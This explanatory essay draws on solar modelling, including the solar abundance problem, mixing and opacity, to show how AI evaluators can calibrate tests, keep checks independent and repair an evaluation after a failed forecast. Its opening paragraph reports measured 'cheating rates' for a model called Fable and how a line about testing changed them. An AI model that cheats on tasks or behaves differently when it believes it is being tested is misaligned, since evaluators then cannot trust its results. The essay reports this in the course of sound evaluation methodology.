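AI evaluators make the same kind of transfer when they reuse their settings for a new model. The GAIA study found that a scaffold's effect can differ greatly between models. Even successive versions of one model can respond differently to the same change. For Fable 5.1, peralice's line about testing multiplied the cheating rate by 0.93. Fable 5.2's rate was 34% without the line, so the same factor predicts about 32% with it, but the measured rate was 7%.

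Overall scores are easier to predict than the effects of settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the possible combinations. They found that a simple formula could fill in most of the missing ones fairly well. After rescaling the scores, it is roughly

score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

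Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ belong to the model, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ to the benchmark. A model with a high offset is good at most things, and the *u* values describe where its strengths differ from the usual pattern. A new model therefore adds three adjustable numbers (its offset, *u*₁ and *u*₂), as many as in the solar fit. The method discourages large values for them, so it can make a rough prediction even from one known score.

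To imitate a real release, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, using older models' scores and a few of each model's own. The median error was 9.20 percentage points with one of the model's own scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Those figures overstate how useful extra scores are, because the calculation counts every score given to the method as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 known scores and the method is given ten of them, a third of the errors are automatically zero. The median over all 30 is then only about the lower quartile of the errors on the 20 scores the method had to predict. In another experiment, which counted only hidden scores, the median error was 4.6 points even though the method was given half of each model's scores.

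An error of that size may still be acceptable for deciding which tests to run. In the same experiment, the method correctly ordered 92% of the pairs of models whose true scores differed by at least five points. But half the errors were larger than 4.6 points, so the method is too imprecise for deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold a few points away.

The predictions were better when the data included benchmarks that closely tracked the one being predicted and models with similar patterns of scores. Given three scores from each of the newest models, the method predicted the rest less accurately after training on the oldest third of models than after training on the middle third. Removing other models from the same company made no clear difference, so coming from the same company is not a good reason to trust old settings for a new model.

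The method predicts public scores, which come from developers and outside testers using many different settings. It can't show whether those settings suit a new model, or whether the model's benchmark scores still relate to its behaviour in use in the same way. The evaluator has to test the new model directly and keep at least a few of those results out of any refit.

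## What to do when an independent check fails

When a held-back result contradicts a fitted evaluation, the evaluator can quickly make the two agree by adjusting a setting. That may be the right repair, but the result can then no longer serve as an independent test. Solar modellers have been dealing with a failed check for more than twenty years, and their disagreements about how to fix the model suggest a procedure for AI evaluations.

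### Fewer metals, worse agreement

In the late 1990s, standard solar models agreed very well with helioseismology on the depth of the convection zone, the surface helium and the speed of sound. The surface metal-to-hydrogen ratios then in use ranged from 0.0274, published in 1989, to 0.0231, published in 1998. According to *Solar chemical composition* (Amarsi and Grevesse, 2026), the ratio came down because researchers began to analyse sunlight with three-dimensional simulations of the Sun's visible surface instead of static one-dimensional models, and increasingly dropped a simplifying assumption about how atoms there absorb and emit light. From the same spectrum, they inferred less carbon, nitrogen and oxygen than before. In 2005 Asplund, Grevesse and Sauval reported a ratio of 0.0165, nearly 30% below the 1998 value.

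Metals make up less than 2% of the Sun's surface by mass, but they absorb a lot of radiation. At the bottom of the convection zone, oxygen supplies about a quarter of the opacity, the gas's resistance to radiation, according to *R-matrix calculations for opacities* (2026). With fewer metals, radiation carries heat outward more easily, and convection starts closer to the surface. The model would also shine too brightly, so the fit lowers the initial helium to compensate.

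The base of the Sun's convection zone has been measured at 0.713 ± 0.001 of the solar radius, and the helium content of its surface at 24.85% ± 0.35%. A standard model in *Higher metal abundances do not solve the solar problem* (Buldgen, Eggenberger and colleagues, 2022), which has a high metal content close to 1990s estimates, gives 0.7148 and 24.4%. A standard model in *A data-driven estimate of the protosolar helium mass fraction* (Buldgen, Kunitomo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent, lower estimate of the metal content and gives 0.7263 and 23.7%. The error in depth grows from about 2 standard errors to 13, and the error in helium from about 1 to 3. Metals may not account for the whole difference, because the two models also use different opacity tables.

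The 2005 composition also worsened the match to the Sun's sound speed. Manchon, Deal and colleagues (2025) note in *Cesam2k20* that a 2008 version of their program was off by up to 1.5% with that composition, and did better with one from 1993.

Cabrera and colleagues point out that the Sun's interior was measured precisely before estimates of its metal content were revised. The test stayed the same while an input to the models changed. If the revision is right, the models agreed so well with the measurements in the 1990s partly because errors cancelled.

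Later analyses raised the ratio again. Asplund and colleagues got 0.0187 in 2021, and Magg and colleagues got 0.0225 in 2022, close to the 1998 value. Magg's group used light from the whole solar disc, whereas Asplund's group had used light from its centre. Magg's group also analysed the light with a one-dimensional atmosphere averaged from simulations. Standard models with the 2022 composition agreed with helioseismology again, and Magg and colleagues concluded that the problem was solved.

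### Finding where the error enters

The quantities used in the fit don't help locate the fault, because every refitted model still has the right luminosity and radius. Buldgen, Canocchi and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Future of Solar modelling* that the mixing-length parameter can compensate for any number of errors in the physics near the surface.

Modellers can at least rule out an imprecise fit as the cause. *Testing the 3-equation Kuhfuss Convection Model using the Sun* (2026) compares a precisely fitted solar model with less precise ones. The position of the bottom of the convection zone differed by no more than 0.00007 of the Sun's radius, far less than the unexplained discrepancy of about 0.013 of the radius.

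Deal and colleagues traced much of a smaller discrepancy to how their two programs calculated opacity. In models without settling, the programs put the bottom of the convection zone at 0.7413 and 0.7387, although the physics was supposed to be the same. When they gave both programs' subroutines the same temperatures, densities and compositions, the equations of state agreed but the opacities differed by 1.5%. Using the same opacity table and interpolation method in both programs removed much of the difference between the models.

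*Helioseismic inference of the solar radiative opacity* (Buldgen, Pain and colleagues, 2025) uses the Sun's oscillations to infer how opaque its gas must be at each depth. Near the bottom of the convection zone, the inferred opacity is about 10% higher than in the commonly used tables. However, one newer theoretical calculation gives about 24% more opacity than the Sun seems to need.

This narrows down the possible causes but doesn't identify which one is responsible. Modellers can infer from the oscillations how steeply the temperature rises with depth, but they have to assume a composition to work out the error in the opacity tables. A model with too few metals would have much the same convection zone as one with too little absorption by each metal, so modellers need other evidence to tell the two errors apart.

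### More metals or more opacity

One repair is to correct the input by putting metals back. Helioseismology offers a partly separate check, because metals slightly change how the gas in the convection zone responds to compression. This method doesn't use the spectrum of sunlight or the opacity tables, but it depends on the equation of state. Amarsi and Grevesse report that a 2024 study by Buldgen and colleagues used it to get metal-to-hydrogen ratios between 0.0175 and 0.0199. That range includes the 0.0191 ± 0.0009 that Amarsi and Grevesse now recommend from spectroscopy, but not Magg's 0.0225. Amarsi and Grevesse both worked on the 2021 analysis, so they are hardly neutral, but the helioseismic result is a better argument for the lower value than another reading of the same spectrum would be.

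The restored agreement may also depend on the choice of opacity table. Buldgen and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to hold with a table other than the one Magg's group used.

Another repair is to keep the lower metals and raise the opacity. Buldgen, Noels and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints on the properties of macroscopic transport in the Sun*, raised it by about 14% in a narrow region just below the convection zone, which moved the zone's lower boundary to between 0.7133 and 0.7136. They state that the increase does not come from any physical process. They chose it to put the boundary in the right place, so the match is not evidence that the opacity is higher.

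Evidence for higher opacity has to come from laboratories and atomic theory. In 2015, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories reported that iron absorbed 30% to 400% more radiation than theory predicted at some wavelengths. This extra absorption would account for about half of the solar discrepancy. Later iron experiments exclude the highest of those values, and measurements of chromium, nickel and oxygen show smaller disagreements with theory. The project behind *R-matrix calculations for opacities* has new results for two ions of oxygen, but not yet for oxygen as a whole or the full solar mixture.

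### Mixing fitted to lithium and beryllium

Neither repair explains the missing lithium. Amarsi and Grevesse estimate that the Sun's surface has 209 times less lithium than the gas that formed the Sun, and about a third less beryllium. Nuclear reactions destroy lithium at about 2.5 million degrees and beryllium at about 3.5 million, but the bottom of the convection zone is now at only 2.2 million. Extra mixing must therefore carry material below the convection zone, deep enough to destroy nearly all the lithium but only some of the beryllium.

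In their work on lithium and beryllium, Buldgen and colleagues represent this extra mixing with a strength that falls as the gas gets denser:

*D* = *D*₀ (*ρ*₀/*ρ*)ⁿ

Here *ρ* is the density at a given depth, *ρ*₀ is the density at the bottom of the convection zone, *D*₀ is the strength of the mixing there and *n* controls how quickly the mixing weakens with depth. Lithium alone cannot determine both *D*₀ and *n*, because strong, shallow mixing can burn as much of it as weaker, deeper mixing. *Using Lithium and Beryllium to Study Structure and Evolution of Rotating Stars* (2025) notes that a model can easily reproduce the Sun's lithium if it has to match nothing else. Beryllium burns deeper than lithium, so it limits how far down the mixing can reach. With *n* = 2, the models destroyed too much beryllium, but values between 3 and 6 worked.

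The same mixing slows the sinking of helium. In the 2026 models of Buldgen and colleagues, surface helium was 23.7% without mixing and 24.8% with it. The second figure is almost exactly the measured value, although nobody had used helium to set the mixing.

If the modellers had fitted the mixing to helium, the match would have been nearly worthless. In one series of these models with *n* = 2, stronger mixing reduces the surface lithium by a factor of about 25, while helium rises only from 24.7% to 24.9%. Those helium values all lie within the measurement error, so every model in the series would have fitted, including ones with far too much or far too little lithium. Lithium and beryllium, by contrast, constrain the mixing closely enough to predict helium.

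For the same reason, the helium result is much better evidence that mixing occurs than that it has any particular strength. The result also depends on the opacity table. With the newer OPLIB table, the models with mixing have only about 23.8% helium, which is nearly three standard errors too low. The beryllium target is uncertain too, since *Using Lithium and Beryllium to Study Structure and Evolution of Rotating Stars* uses a higher surface value, which would leave less depletion to explain.

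A 2024 measurement of the Sun's beryllium has ruled out one physical explanation in its present form. Eggenberger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that rotation and a magnetic instability cause the mixing. When the strength of this mixing is fitted to the Sun's lithium, it leaves little more than a third of the surface beryllium that Amarsi and colleagues measured.

The table shows what each repair does to depth and helium, and which extra measurements the modellers used.

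| Model | Targets added to the standard three | Bottom of the convection zone | Surface helium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-rich, standard | None | 0.7148 | 24.4% |
| Metal-rich, with mixing | Lithium | 0.7174 to 0.7182 | 25.0% to 25.2% |
| Lower metals, standard | None | 0.7263 | 23.7% |
| Lower metals, with mixing | Lithium and beryllium | 0.7255 | 24.8% |
| Lower metals, with mixing and extra opacity | Lithium, beryllium and depth | 0.7133 to 0.7136 | 24.9% to 25.0% |
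| Measured | | 0.713 ± 0.001 | 24.85% ± 0.35% |

The model with lower metals, mixing and extra opacity looks best, but it was fitted to the depth of the convection zone. It fails a further test, because the flux it predicts for neutrinos from the CNO cycle is 43% below the Borexino measurement, a gap of 3.5 standard errors. The metal-rich models with mixing come much closer, at about 17% below. Metals that fell onto the young Sun might have enriched its centre, but only by about 5%, which is too little to close the gap. According to Amarsi and Grevesse, the latest nuclear reaction rates make the discrepancy worse.

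The dispute remains open in 2026. The helioseismic estimate of the surface composition suggests a lower metal content, while CNO neutrino measurements suggest a higher one in the core. Cabrera and colleagues call the picture "genuinely unsettled". Amarsi and Grevesse prefer the name "Solar Modelling Problem" to the older "Solar Abundance Problem" because they doubt that the measured abundances are at fault.

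### Why a closer sound-speed match is not enough

Manchon and colleagues warn that closer agreement with the Sun's speed of sound is not enough to make a solar model better, so it can't be the only basis for ranking the repairs. Of their five models, the one that matched best leaves out rotation and keeps almost all of its lithium.

That comparison was also uneven. The modellers had given the winning model an extra adjustable parameter and fitted the model to the time sound takes to cross the convection zone, but had not fitted the other four models to that measurement. The winning model's more accurate sound speed may therefore be partly due to the extra measurement it was fitted to.

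Newer opacity tables involve a similar trade-off. In their review of solar modelling, Buldgen and colleagues report that two of them improve the modelled sound speed but lower surface helium to well below its measured range. A modeller who checked only the sound speed would count either table as an improvement.

### Repairing an evaluation after a failed forecast

The company with the customer-service assistant could face the same problem. Its evaluator adjusted the instructions, the turn limit and the grader until the test matched version 1's real success rate of 62%. Suppose the test then gives 71% for version 2, but after release version 2 settles only 61% of real requests. With 500 invented requests and several thousand real ones, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain a 10-point gap.

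The evaluator should look for the source of the error before changing anything. Recounting version 1's real rate with the current software gives 62% again, so the company has not changed how it counts. No runs crashed during the test. But the evaluator had loosened the grader, which may now accept bad answers. The invented requests may also be too easy, because only 10% of them leave out the order number, compared with 35% of the real requests logged before version 2's release.

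Next, the evaluator should refit the test under each explanation and check it against both the original target and the one it failed. If the grader is at fault, a corrected grader would have to reject about 14 of every 100 answers it now accepts to bring version 2 down to 61%. That would also lower version 1 to about 53%. The evaluator could perhaps bring version 1 back to 62% by allowing more turns, because there are three settings to adjust and only one target to match. A successful refit would therefore be weak evidence that the grader is at fault, and it makes more sense to check the grader directly. People mark 100 of version 2's accepted answers by hand and find only 3 wrong, far fewer than the 14 this explanation requires.

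If the requests are at fault, the test needs a new setting for the share that lack an order number. The evaluator could raise that share until version 2 scores 61%, which would take about 38%. But a new setting should have its own target, and here the log supplies one, 35%. Version 2 settles 74% of the invented requests that include the number and 40% of those that don't, so its score becomes

0.65 × 74% + 0.35 × 40% ≈ 62%

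The two methods of setting the share produce nearly the same test, but only the log-based method could have failed to explain the result. If missing order numbers had made little difference to version 2, correcting their share would have left its score near 71%.

Version 1 always asked customers for missing details and settled about 62% of each kind of request. Because its score did not depend on the share of each kind, the original fit could not reveal the fault.

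The evaluator should now mark version 2's 61% as used, even though the new share came from the log. That figure started the search, and the evaluator would probably have kept looking if missing order numbers had not explained it. This concern applies less strongly to the solar model, where the modellers already knew the surface helium when they added mixing.

The company may already have the data for a fresh test. The revised evaluation predicts that version 2's settlement rate is 34 percentage points higher for complete requests than for incomplete ones. The overall rate of 61% does not imply this gap, since both rates could have been 61%. The evaluator writes down the prediction before asking for the breakdown, which shows that version 2 settled 72% of complete requests and 41% of incomplete ones, a gap of 31 points. The evaluator does not use this result to adjust any settings, so it still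 counts as evidence for the revised evaluation.

If no fresh check were available, the evaluator would have to narrow the claim. Even with this check, the company knows only that the revised test accounts for two versions whose rates it had already measured. To use the score in a release decision, the company needs evidence that the test can predict the next version's rate.

### A record of what has been used

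Manchon and colleagues list the adjustable parameters of each solar model next to the measurements used to fit them, which is how a reader can spot the extra target behind the best sound speed. An evaluator can keep a similar list and add the tests. A test is used up once its result has changed a setting or helped to choose between explanations. The company's record might look like this:

| Entry | Set from or compared with | Result | Status |
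|---|---|---|---|
| **Settings** | | | |
| Instructions, turn limit and grader criteria | Version 1's real rate, 62% | Test gives 62% | Target used. Three settings share it, so their separate values mean little. |
| Share of requests without an order number | Requests logged before version 2's release | Raised from 10% to 35% | Target used. Setting added after a failed test. |
| **Tests** | | | |
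| Version 2's overall rate | Real requests after release | Forecast 71%, real rate 61%. Revised test gives 62%. | Failed, then used. It prompted the new setting. |
| Hand-marking of 100 accepted answers | About 14 wrong if the grader is at fault | 3 wrong | Used to choose between two explanations. |
| Version 2's gap between complete and incomplete requests | Real requests after release | Forecast 34 points, real gap 31 | Passed. It changed nothing and still counts. |
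| Version 3's overall rate | Real requests after release | Forecast due before release | Unused |
| **Remaining claim** | | For requests like those in the log, the test accounts for the overall rates of versions 1 and 2 and for version 2's weakness on incomplete requests. | It has not yet correctly forecast a new version's overall rate, so the company should not base a release decision on its score. |
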